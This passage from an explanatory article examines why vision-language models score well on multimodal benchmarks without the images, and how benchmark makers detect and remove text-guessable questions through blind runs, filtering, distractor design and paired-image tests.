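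Correcting for chance also affects the paper's claim that blind accuracy exceeded the accuracy gained from images for every model on every benchmark. GPT-5.1 gained 28.1 points from images on MMMU-Pro, which is less than its blind accuracy of 47.9% but more than the 22.9 points by which its blind accuracy exceeds chance. Even without the correction, the claim conflicts with counts elsewhere in the paper. Gemini-3-Pro scored 37.9% blind on MedXpertQA-MM and gained 39.9 points from images, and it scored 32.1% blind on MicroVQA and gained 36.7 points. On all three benchmarks with published counts, it had the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them, so a model can score well with images without scoring well blind.

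Both ratios compare totals, but the questions answered correctly in each run may differ. Of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions, GPT-5.1 answered about 1,315 correctly with images and 829 without. The two sets must share at least 829 + 1,315 − 1,730 = 414 questions and can share at most 829. So of the questions the model answered correctly with images, it also answered between 31% and 63% correctly without them. The raw ratio of 0.63 is the upper end of that range. Saving the result for each question in both runs would give the exact share.

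How much the images help also depends on the settings. Ahmed and colleagues found that images raised average accuracy on a sample of MedXpertQA-MM by only about 1 point, to about 43%, compared with the 17 to 40 points in the table above. They tested different models, most of which had only 128 tokens for their replies, while those in the *Mirage* study could reason at length. On MMMU-Pro, the short replies scored 6% without images and 10% with them, far below random guessing, so cut-off or unreadable answers probably explain most of that result. A small gap between scores with and without images is evidence about a benchmark only if the models could do reasonably well on it with the images.

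### Telling the model that the image is missing

Benchmark makers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tested whether this gives the same result as removing the image without saying so. They told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and added "Take your best guess based on your knowledge and write your reason". Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, the model did better without the added text in 23, better with it in 5, and equally well in 2. If the two prompts worked equally well and the subjects were independent, a split this uneven would occur about once in a thousand tries.

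The model had the same question and options in both runs, so Asadi and colleagues infer that it answers in two different modes. In their account, a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the obvious clues in the text. Otherwise it behaves as if it had seen an image and constructs a description that fits the question, drawing on patterns it would not use in a deliberate guess. If so, they point out, screening questions with a guessing prompt would miss many that a model can answer without the image.

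The practical warning holds whatever the cause. The evidence for two modes is weaker, because the added text changed several things at once:

- It asked for a written reason, which the original prompt did not. A request for an explanation can change how a model reasons and whether a program can read its final answer.
- It contradicted the sentence before it. The prompt still told the model to answer based on the provided image, then said that the image had been removed.
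- It may have led the model to decline more often. If refusals counted as wrong, accuracy would fall even though the model could have picked the right option when forced.

The tests of prompt wording showed that ordinary changes can also move accuracy by several points, and this comparison used only one wording and one model. A better test would ask for a reason in both runs, state in only one of them that the image is missing, and repeat the comparison with several wordings. If the difference persisted among the replies that contain a readable answer, the two-mode account would be much more convincing. Until then, an evaluator who wants to know how often a model can answer from the text alone should run the unchanged prompt, and can also run the guessing prompt. An item that a model gets right under either prompt doesn't require the image.

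### Benchmarks with low blind accuracy

Newer blind runs show that models don't always score highly without the images. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 960 items from ten sets of visual questions, including V\*Bench, and reduced each item's options to the correct answer and one randomly chosen distractor. With the images, 20 models scored between 57% and 94%. Without them, every model scored between 49% and 60%, where chance is 50%. The strongest model scored 93.5% with images. Even if it also had the highest blind score, 60%, its ratio of blind to with-image accuracy would be 0.23 after subtracting chance from both scores, compared with a misleading 0.64 before the correction.

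These items mostly ask about details that general knowledge can't supply, such as the position of an object in a particular photo. Questions in MMMU-Pro and the medical benchmarks often describe a case in detail and test subject knowledge, so a model with that knowledge can rule out some options without the image. Some of the difference in blind accuracy therefore reflects what the benchmarks are meant to test. A medical question may need both the image and expert knowledge, and a model with only the knowledge will still beat chance.

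The main purpose of HumanVQA was to measure how well people answer the same items under controlled conditions. The researchers recorded 35,136 answers from 153 participants, who saw each image for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question before or after the image.

| Viewing condition | Human accuracy, two options |
|---|---|
| 80 ms, question afterwards | 66.9% |
| 80 ms, question first | 68.7% |
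| Unlimited time, question afterwards | 75.8% |
| Unlimited time, question first | 81.0% |

Thirteen of the 20 models beat the people in the first row, but only six beat those in the last. A claim that a model is better than humans is therefore hard to judge without the viewing conditions. Kang and colleagues found that benchmark papers almost never give them: of 101 papers they checked, 52 had no human score and only one stated a time limit. On the V\*Bench items, people scored 48% after a glimpse, no better than guessing, and only 61% with unlimited time, because the details were too small on a screen of fixed size. Even when an image is shown, it can provide almost no usable information to people, or to a model that receives it at low resolution. None of the four conditions withheld the image entirely, so the study doesn't measure how well people could guess from the text alone.

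Singla and colleagues tried to control how much models could infer from the question alone. They collected 540 images from 21 existing datasets and had Gemini-2.5-Pro write four new questions about each. It based three on the original question or on smaller questions about the image, and the fourth on the image alone. Models answered in free text, and another language model judged the answers. Six open models of up to about 11 billion parameters scored 1% to 9% without the images. On the original questions, they scored 40% to 69% with the images and 5% to 9% without.

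The low blind scores partly reflect the format. A free-text question has no options, so chance accuracy is close to zero and there are no weak distractors to rule out. Models might score much higher blind on the same questions in multiple-choice form. Singla and colleagues did not run the commercial models blind, partly because of the cost, and larger models may be better at guessing likely answers. Their result is good evidence that small models can't guess these answers in free text, but little evidence about the leading models.

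All eleven models in the study did worst on the questions written from the image alone, which the researchers take as a sign that the easier questions let models rely on text. With images, Qwen3.5-9B scored 58.7% on one set of questions that drew on the original text and 42.0% on those written from the image, a difference of 16.7 points. Without images, it scored 8.7% and 3.9% on the same two sets, a difference of only 4.8 points, so lost text clues can account for only a small part of the drop. Another reason may be that the new questions ask for different and harder things. Human reviewers also had to correct 42.8% of the reference answers that Gemini had written for these questions.

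### Inventing an image or following the text

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model can answer correctly without the image through two different behaviours that look alike. In the first, which the paper calls textual bias, the model answers directly from the words and uses no visual information. In the second, which involves a spurious image, it forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answers from that.

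They looked for evidence inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They asked each question with and without its image. They labelled the reply given with the image "mirage-like" if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model had said without the image that it needed it. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal activations while the image was present. To keep the classifiers from relying on the topic, they paired light rewordings of the same question that had led to different labels. Linear classifiers were right in about 57% to 81% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, and usually did best on VQA-RAD.

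Ben-Levi and colleagues explain this pattern by how much the question text helps. They compared the probability that a model gives the correct answer after reading the question with the probability it gives after an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?":

PHI = log *p*(correct answer | question) − log *p*(correct answer | empty prompt).

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. If the logarithms are natural, reading an MMMU-Pro question typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable, while reading a VQA-RAD question made it less probable. The researchers conclude that confident answers on VQA-RAD come mostly from spurious images, and that those on the other benchmarks come from both spurious images and text clues. If so, removing text clues from a benchmark would prevent only some of these confident answers.

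They present the distinction as a hypothesis, and it needs to remain one for now because their evidence is correlational. They did not change the activations to see whether the answers changed. The label is also uncertain. A model that correctly reads a normal chest X-ray and answers "no" may give the same answer when the X-ray is missing, and the method would then label its correct reading mirage-like.

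### Why training may leave the image unused

An argument from October 2026 traces the behaviour to the way these models learn. During training, a model receives an image, a question and the correct answer, and its loss on the example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that answer. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores images. The difference in average loss is

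*L*(ignores images) − *L*(best) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*).

*H*(*A* | *Q*) is the average uncertainty about the answer *A* given the question *Q*, and *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) is the average uncertainty given both the question and the image *V*. The difference between them, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the image adds to what the question already reveals about the answer. When the question already makes the answer predictable, the image can add little, so a model that uses the image has nearly the same training loss as one that doesn't.

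Suppose the obvious answer is correct for 90% of four-option questions like the umbrella item, and one particular alternative is correct for the other 10%. A model that guesses uniformly has an average loss of log 4, or about 1.39. One that ignores the image but has learned the 90% pattern has a loss of 0.33, and one that reads every image perfectly has a loss of 0. Learning the pattern in the text therefore removes about three quarters of the loss, and only the remaining quarter depends on using the image. Since a vision-language model usually starts from a language model that already knows many such patterns, the improvement from text may come first.

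The argument applies only to predictable questions. Using the image still lowers the loss, slightly on these questions and by much more where the text gives little indication of the answer. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, the five models in the blind run averaged 12% without the image and 89% with it. Training on many such examples strongly rewards reading the image. How much the image matters in the training data of commercial models is unknown, and accuracy on public benchmarks is a poor guide to it.

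Ordinary training data pairs each question with its own image, so the loss never penalises a model for answering when the image is missing or wrong. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples. They measured how often it answered as if the image supported its answer when the image was blank or belonged to another question. They did not count replies that acknowledged the problem or described what the wrong image showed.

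| Training examples | Unsupported answers, blank image | Unsupported answers, wrong image from the same field | Declined with the right image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72% | 37% | 2% |
| Right images only | 100% | 94% | 0% |
| Right images, and blank ones with a refusal as the answer | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| Right, blank and wrong images | 0% | 17% | 22% |

After more training on ordinary examples, models almost always answered without the image, while training on examples where the correct answer was to decline made them do so less often. This supports the claim that models answer without an image partly because nothing in their training taught them to decline. However, the model trained to decline also declined more than a fifth of the questions that came with the right image.

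### What the model did when it had the image

A model that can answer an item correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one. A person who sees the photo of the man at the bus stop would answer "an umbrella", and would guess the same without the photo. A model that never uses the photo could give the same two answers, so the answers don't distinguish between them. When a model can guess an item, its correct answer with the image is therefore only weak evidence that it used the image. One response is to remove such items from the benchmark.

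Low blind accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction. The model in the third row of the table above had learned to decline whenever the image was blank, so it would have scored close to zero on black images and appeared to depend completely on the image. Yet when it received a wrong image from the same field, it answered as if that image supported the question 92% of the time. It had learned to recognise blank images but had not learned to check whether an image matched the question. Detecting this requires a test that changes what the image shows instead of blanking it.

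## Finding and removing questions that text alone gives away

When models score well without the images, a benchmark maker needs to find out which questions they can guess and why. The two main reasons are that a model may have learned the answer in pretraining (its initial training on huge amounts of general text) and that the benchmark's questions and answers may follow patterns a model can learn.

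### General knowledge and patterns in the test

*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) gives examples of questions that a model could answer without the image. One biology question mentions oxaloacetate, a molecule central to the Krebs cycle, and includes the Krebs cycle as an option, so a model that knows some biochemistry doesn't need the diagram. Another question asks for the colour of a sidewalk, and grey is the obvious guess.

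*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, November 2025) describes patterns that come from the benchmark itself. VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions about indoor videos, such as how many chairs there are or how large a room is, and most are built from templates. The answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". CV-Bench, which tests counting and spatial judgement in still images, asks which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are closer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and bookcases are closer in none of the 42 that include them.

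A model may also have memorised benchmark questions that leaked into its training data. To estimate this, *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* compares a vision-language model's blind score with the score of the language model it was built from:

leakage = max(0, blind score − score of the original language model).

The largest gap on MMMU was 17.9 points, for Sphinx-X-MoE, which scored 43.6% without the images while its underlying language model scored 25.7%. But the language model scored 35.1% when the prompt included two worked examples, which discourage refusals and badly formatted answers. This reduces the gap to 8.5 points, some of which could come from knowledge that Sphinx-X-MoE gained legitimately from further training.

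### Training a model on the test set's own text

Brown and colleagues propose a test that separates learnable patterns from prior knowledge:

1. Remove the images and split the questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a text-only model on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the parts.
3. Have the model answer the questions in the fifth part.
4. Repeat with a fresh copy of the model until every part has been the fifth.

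No question is ever answered by a model that trained on it. The score *s*(*x*) of a multiple-choice question *x* is the probability that the trained model gives to the correct option. For questions with a numerical answer, it is a measure of accuracy that gives partial credit for near misses. With *s*₀(*x*) for the score of the same model before this training, the gain is

gain(*x*) = *s*(*x*) − *s*₀(*x*).

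Knowledge from pretraining raises both scores, so the average gain mostly reflects what the model learned from the other test questions. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B as the text-only model:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
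| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Training on the other MMMU questions barely helped the model, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the same questions correctly without images. Correct answers on MMMU without images therefore seem to come mostly from knowledge. Testing a model without images can't show whether it relies on knowledge or on patterns it could learn from other questions, unless it is also trained on those questions. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5), but training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

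The measured gains depend on the scoring method and vary between runs. On MMMU, the gain is −0.7 points when averaging probabilities but 5.4 points when counting correct answers. On CV-Bench, it ranged from about 13 to 18 points across repeated runs. Questions about the same room can also appear in both the training and test parts, but keeping them in the same part lowered the gain on VSI-Bench only to 17.0 points. A small gain does not rule out patterns in the text, because a stronger model might find some that Qwen2-7B missed.

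These patterns matter even if nobody trains on the test set, because similar training data contains them too. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to write 10,000 questions about other rooms and trained the vision-language model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without them. Someone who saw only the first increase could easily have mistaken it for better spatial understanding.

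To find out which patterns are responsible, the researchers also trained a random forest, a simple model that combines many decision trees, on features they designed by hand. The forest runs in seconds on an ordinary processor. For questions about an object's size, it relied almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm with a standard deviation of only 3 cm, so a model can answer without seeing the dishwasher. Ceiling lights are much harder to guess because they average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm. A benchmark maker could drop the dishwasher questions or choose objects that vary more in size.

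### Pruning and the comparison with random removal

Brown and colleagues use the question scores in a procedure called iterative bias pruning. It removes the batch of questions with the highest scores, retrains the text-only model on the rest, and recalculates the scores. It repeats these steps until it has removed a set number of questions or no remaining score exceeds a threshold. Recalculating is necessary because each removal changes the patterns in the remaining questions. For example, if the procedure removes many counting questions with the answer "2", "3" may become the best guess.

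Removing guessable questions lowers blind accuracy almost by definition, so a lower blind score is weak evidence that the pruning worked. Brown and colleagues therefore looked at the gap between a model's scores with and without vision, and compared it with the gap after removing equally many questions at random. These are the results for LLaVA-Video-7B after its training on the 10,000 similar questions:

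| Version of VSI-Bench | Questions removed | Score with video | Blind score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Random removal | 54% | – | – | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| Iterative pruning within each question type | 54% | – | – | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Filters written by hand | 54% | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

The researchers released the version in the last row, VSI-Bench-Debiased. They wrote a separate filter for each type of question, such as one that removes questions about objects close to the average size for their kind. The automated procedure worked less well than these filters, though better than chance. When applied without regard to question type, it removed 19.5% of the questions but left the gap unchanged at 12.4.

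The benefit also depends on the model, because removing the patterns has little effect on a model that never learned them. The gap grew by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning in video, but by at most 2.2 points for the five models with lower blind scores.

On MMMU, pruning did no better than random removal. Pruning 100 questions changed the gap of one model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, from 6.7 to 7.5 points, while 1,000 random removals of the same size gave gaps between 4.6 and 8.8. This is expected for a benchmark with few learnable patterns, but the comparison is weak because this model's gap barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased either.

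Pruning also changes what a benchmark tests. The filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues recommend VSI-Bench-Debiased as a separate test rather than a replacement. They did not rerun their text-only test on the debiased version. Removing questions about objects of typical size leaves a surplus of questions about unusually large and small ones, a pattern that a model could learn. Which questions are removed also depends on the text-only model used to find them. When LLaMA-3-8B replaced Qwen2-7B, about 40% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions changed.

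### The text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model on a much larger supply of similar questions. ReXVQA contains about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays, divided into public training and test sets and a private test set. The researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5 with only 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of the training questions, without the X-rays. On held-out test questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models they compared it with and scored more than 10% above the radiologists' average. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its pretraining data is unlikely to have included the questions.

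The radiologists' scores come from a small study in *ReXVQA* (2025), in which three readers answered questions on 200 randomly chosen cases and scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model that received the X-rays, scored 83.8%. The text-only model had also been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, an advantage the radiologists presumably lacked.

The result therefore shows that a model can exceed the radiologists' average on this benchmark without seeing an X-ray, not that a small language model knows more about chest X-rays than a radiologist. Beating radiologists on ReXVQA is thus poor evidence that a vision-language model can read X-rays, especially if it trained on the benchmark's public questions. The experiment doesn't establish whether the leading vision-language models rely on the same patterns.

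### Four ways to filter a benchmark

Most benchmark makers use a simpler method. They test existing models on the questions without the images and remove the questions that the models answer correctly. They differ mainly in which models they use, how many times they test them, and how many correct answers it takes to remove a question.

| Filter | Blind test | A question goes if | Questions before and after |
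|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar (2024) | Eight language models, one answer each | More than two models are right | 22,401 → 11,607 |
| MMMU-Pro (2024) | Four language models, ten answers each | At least three models are right more than five times | – |
| B-Clean (2026) | Every model in the comparison, one answer each | Any model is right | 1,730 → 428 (on MMMU-Pro) |
| MMGist (2026) | Five vision-language models, eight answers each | Average accuracy exceeds 50%, or 80% for yes/no questions | 23,250 → 13,785 |

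For MMStar, three experts then selected 1,500 of the remaining questions by hand. For MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues sampled 60 questions from each of the 30 subjects, and reviewers removed another 70 whose connection to the image was unclear. Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for comparing a particular group of models on an existing benchmark.

Yuan and colleagues built MMGist, published in June 2026, by filtering questions from 18 benchmarks in three stages. The text-only test removed 40.7% of the questions. They then dropped those that nearly all of twelve models could answer with the images, and finally those with wrong or ambiguous answer keys, which left 7,262 questions. Only 15.7% of the MMMU questions remained after all three stages, compared with 96.0% of those from ZeroBench, a deliberately difficult visual test.

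A filter catches only the questions that its models can answer without images. Yue and colleagues used open language models from 2024, and by the time of B-Clean newer commercial models could answer almost half of MMMU-Pro without images. MMGist's panel consists mostly of small, inexpensive models, such as GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models can probably answer some of the surviving questions without images too.

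### How many questions a filter removes by luck

Models sometimes guess correctly even when the text contains no clues, so every filter also removes some questions that need the image. The expected share is easy to calculate for four-option questions if the models guess at random and independently of one another. B-Clean keeps a question only if all the models get it wrong. With three models, it would therefore remove

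1 − 0.75³ = 57.8%

of the questions even if every one of them required the image. For five-option questions, the figure is 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%.

The same assumption gives very different results for the other filters. Repeated answers help if a model guesses afresh each time, but much less if it always settles on the same option:

| Filter | Removed by luck, fresh guess each time | Removed by luck, same guess each time |
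|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 0.003% | 5.1% |
| MMGist | 0.02% | 10.4% |
| MMStar | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| B-Clean with three models | 57.8% | 57.8% |

Real models resemble one another, so their guesses are not independent. In the extreme case where they always guess alike, each filter would remove 25% of the questions by luck. B-Clean's true figure is therefore probably below 57.8%, and the figures for MMMU-Pro and MMGist could be higher than in the table.

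Asadi and colleagues applied B-Clean with GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. It removed 75.3% of MMMU-Pro, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77.0% of MicroVQA. They explain that the high rates reflect a mixture of leaked questions, hidden patterns and other causes, but luck could account for a large part. On MMMU-Pro, suppose that the text gives away a share *k* of the questions and the models guess independently on the rest. The removal rate is then

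*k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.578.

This equals 75.3% when *k* is about 41%. The text would then give away 41% of the questions, and B-Clean would remove another 34% because of lucky guesses.

If clues in the text make certain questions easy, different models should get the same questions right without the image. On MMMU-Pro, 428 questions survived, compared with the 252 expected if the three models' successes were unrelated. On MicroVQA, 240 survived, close to the expected 219. MMMU-Pro therefore seems to have many questions that all three models can easily guess, while their successes on MicroVQA overlapped less. On many MicroVQA questions, the models may have ruled out a distractor or two and then guessed differently among the remaining options.

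### Scores on the questions that remain

B-Clean also lowers the scores of the models it uses as filters. A filter model that learns nothing from the images and gives the same answers with and without them scores zero on the cleaned benchmark, because B-Clean has removed every question it got right. If it instead guesses afresh, it scores 20% on average on five-option questions. The filtering alone can therefore push a filter model's score below chance.

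GPT-5.1's result on MicroVQA fits this explanation. Its accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the full benchmark to 15.4% on the cleaned one, which is 37 correct answers out of 240. Random guessing would give about 48 with five options per question, or about 53 at the 22.0% chance accuracy that *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) reports for the benchmark. Bad luck could produce some of the shortfall, but deleting the questions that a model happened to guess correctly makes such a low score much more likely. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating these scores as absolute measures or comparing them with those of models that took no part in the cleaning.

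The questions that survive are also more likely to be faulty. Models rarely match a wrong answer key by guessing from the text, so a blind filter tends to keep questions with wrong keys. After Yuan and colleagues applied their first two filters, their reviewers removed 1,569 of the remaining 8,831 questions (17.8%) as defective. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports a similar effect in text benchmarks, where filtering out the questions that one model could answer favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed. The filtering also lowered scores most for models related to the filtering model, and the ranking changed depending on which model was used to filter.

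One remedy is to filter with models outside the comparison. If that's impractical, the evaluator can ask each question several times in different option orders and remove it only when most answers are correct. This prevents most removals caused by a model guessing independently each time, though a model that keeps choosing the same option wherever it appears can still be right by luck. It also helps to publish scores on the full benchmark, the filtered benchmark, and a version with the same number of questions removed at random.

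### Why one filter keeps the ranking and another changes it

Yuan and colleagues compared the scores of 27 models on the original pool and on MMGist. Average accuracy fell by 20.3 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The rank correlation was 0.98, and the top three stayed the same. Asadi and colleagues, by contrast, found that B-Clean changed the order of three models on two of three benchmarks:

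| Benchmark | Model | Full | After B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 41.1% |

Both results can be true because a rank correlation depends on how many models there are. With *n* models and *d* for the change in each model's rank, Spearman's rank correlation is

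ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all *d*²) / [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

When two models with adjacent ranks swap places, the sum of *d*² is 2, so ρ is 0.9994 among 27 models but 0.5 among three.

The 27 models also differ widely in ability, scoring from 39.7% to 77.3% on the original pool, so any reasonable filter would keep the strongest above the weakest. But models with similar scores did change places. GPT-5 was fifth on the original pool with 70.0%, just ahead of three models with 69.6%, and fell to eighth on MMGist, behind all three. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 18th to 22nd. The correlation of 0.98 is therefore good evidence that filtering preserves the broad order, but we can't use it to tell which of two similar models is better. It is also high partly because every question in MMGist comes from the original pool.

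The swaps after B-Clean are just as hard to interpret. Gemini-3-Pro came first on every benchmark before and after cleaning. The other two models ended up 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro and 2 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM. These gaps amount to about five and ten questions, too few to say which model is better. However, GPT-5.1 had led the other model by 8 points on the full MMMU-Pro, and losing such a lead is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The lead may have come from questions that don't need the image, or the filter may have treated the two models differently. The published totals aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

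### Writing better distractors

A benchmark maker can replace a guessable question's wrong options instead of deleting the question. In the umbrella item, few people would hold a suitcase or a guitar over their heads, so the umbrella is the most likely answer from the text alone. If the wrong options were a newspaper, a jacket and a plastic bag, the question would be harder to answer without the photo.

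Chao, Hu and Sha (2017), in *Being Negative but Constructively*, studied this problem in Visual7W, whose questions have four options. They trained a small model that was given only the options, and it chose correctly 52.9% of the time. One reason was that people had written the distractors for each question, so the correct answers to other questions appeared among them less often than expected by chance. A model could therefore do well by choosing phrases that were often correct elsewhere.

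They propose three rules for distractors:

- Each distractor should be as likely to be a correct answer elsewhere in the benchmark as it is to be a wrong one.
- Some distractors should fit the question, so that a model can't find the answer without the image.
- Some should fit the image, so that a model can't find the answer without the question.

To follow these rules automatically, they took three distractors from the correct answers to similar questions and three from the correct answers to other questions about the same image. This gave each question seven options.

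| What the model or person sees | Original options | New options |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9% | 17.7% |
| Image and options | 62.4% | 23.6% |
| Question and options | 58.2% | 37.8% |
| Everything | 65.7% | 52.0% |
| Everything (humans) | 88.4% | 84.1% |
| Random choice | 25.0% | 14.3% |

Human accuracy fell only slightly, so most of the new questions were still answerable. But the model could still do much better than chance from the question and options alone. Using only one kind of distractor made this worse. When all the distractors came from other questions about the same image, the model scored 84.1% without seeing the image, because most of those distractors didn't fit the question. Since removing one text cue can introduce another, questions need to be tested again without the image after each rewrite.

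The people who write distractors should also see the image. *Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond* (2023) notes that annotators who can't see it have to invent content, which leads to repetitive and irrelevant options. This problem is particularly likely with short questions such as "What is going to happen next?"

Language models can write distractors quickly but can introduce new clues to the answer. Burgess and colleagues asked biologists to write questions about microscope images and had a language model turn them into multiple-choice items. GPT-4o answered 93% of the first version correctly without the images, often because the distractors were vague or biologically implausible. The researchers then built RefineBot, in which one model answers a question and explains how, and another rewrites the question and its distractors to defeat that strategy.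 The process repeats until the first model fails or the rewritten question no longer matches the original. The biologist who wrote each question checked the final version.

RefineBot lowered accuracy with images for all seven models in the comparison. OpenAI's o1, for example, fell from 81.6% to 52.8%, a relative drop of 35%. The largest relative drop was 41%, for GPT-4o, one of the two models that RefineBot had used. Rewriting questions until a model fails therefore creates a bias like that of B-Clean, though a smaller one. In the blind runs by Asadi and colleagues, newer models still scored between 32% and 45% on the finished benchmark, well above chance.

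Harder distractors are also more likely to be correct by mistake. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write distractors based on typical errors, such as misreading the image or misunderstanding a concept. A separate step rated each question from 1 to 5 for having exactly one correct answer and revised those that scored below 4. On MMMU, four models averaged 41.8% accuracy with the original human distractors and 40.7% with the new ones. Without the revision step, accuracy fell to 37.8%, but the average rating also fell, which suggests that some of the added difficulty came from faulty questions. Human annotators judged 95% of the questions rated 5 to be correct, but only 84% of those rated 4, so questions that pass this check still need human review.

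## Changing the image to see whether the answer follows it

Removing guessable questions makes a correct answer better evidence of image grounding, which means that the answer depends on the relevant content of the image. A more direct check is to change the image and compare the answers. Suppose an editor swaps two objects in the umbrella photo, so that the man holds the newspaper over his head and has the folded umbrella under his arm. The question and options stay the same, but the correct answer is now the newspaper. This is a decisive change, so the model's answer should change too. Shifting the original photo four pixels to the left is a harmless change, so the answer should stay the same.

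A model has to pass both tests. A model that ignores the image always passes the harmless-change test, because nothing it relies on has changed. A model that picks at random among four options gives a new answer after three quarters of decisive changes, but also after three quarters of harmless ones.

### Pairs of images with different answers

In an early test with clipart, *Yin and Yang* (2015) added a second, closely related scene for nearly every yes/no question, so that the answer was "yes" for one scene and "no" for the other. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) did the same with photographs for the second version of the VQA dataset. Workers saw a question, its answer and 24 photos similar to the original, and were asked to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new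 photo, and their most common reply became its answer key.

A model that uses only the text receives the same input for both photos, so unless it samples at random, it gives the same answer twice and is right at most once. Its accuracy on single images can reach 50%, but its pair accuracy, the share of pairs with both answers correct, is zero. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) describes this pattern for the clipart pairs, where always guessing the most common answer is right for about half of the single scenes but never for both scenes in a pair. Random guessing among *n* options gives a pair accuracy of 1/*n*², or 25% with two options and 6.25% with four.

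The answers to each question have to vary, because making "yes" and "no" equally common across the whole dataset would not have the same effect. In the original VQA dataset, the answer to questions starting with "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time, so a model could do well from the opening words alone.

Finding such pairs among real photos is difficult. Workers found no suitable photo for 22% of the questions, partly because some answers hardly vary, such as the colour of a banana. For about 9% of questions, the new photo had the same answer as the old one, so a model could be right on both without changing its answer. When Goyal and colleagues tested one model of the time, it was correct on both photos in 13.5% of pairs and gave identical answers in 59.9%. Training it on the paired data raised the first figure to 17.7% and lowered the second to 49.4%.

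### Two images and two questions

Each sample in *NaturalBench* (2024) combines two photos with two questions, and the correct answer changes with both the photo and the question. *NaturalBench* selected photos whose captions two older vision models had confused, used ChatGPT to write questions whose answers would differ between the photos, and kept a question only if two people agreed on the answers. The 7,600 English samples use yes/no or two-option questions.

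With only two possible answers, a model that gets exactly one photo of a pair right must have given the same answer to both. The published scores therefore also reveal how often each model repeated itself, provided that every reply was readable:

share of repeated answers = 2 × (accuracy on single images − pair accuracy).

| Model | Single images | Both images | All four combinations | Repeated answers |
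|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% | 6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% | 34% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.3% | 37.7% | 12.7% | 59% |
| Random choice | 50.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% | 50% |

Occasional mistakes also produce repeated answers. If o3's errors were independent of one another, it would repeat its answer on 24% of pairs (2 × 0.861 × 0.139), which is close to its actual rate. For LLaVA, the same calculation gives 44%, well below the actual 59%. The table is therefore good evidence that LLaVA, the older model, tended to give the same answer whatever the photo showed, but not that o3 did.

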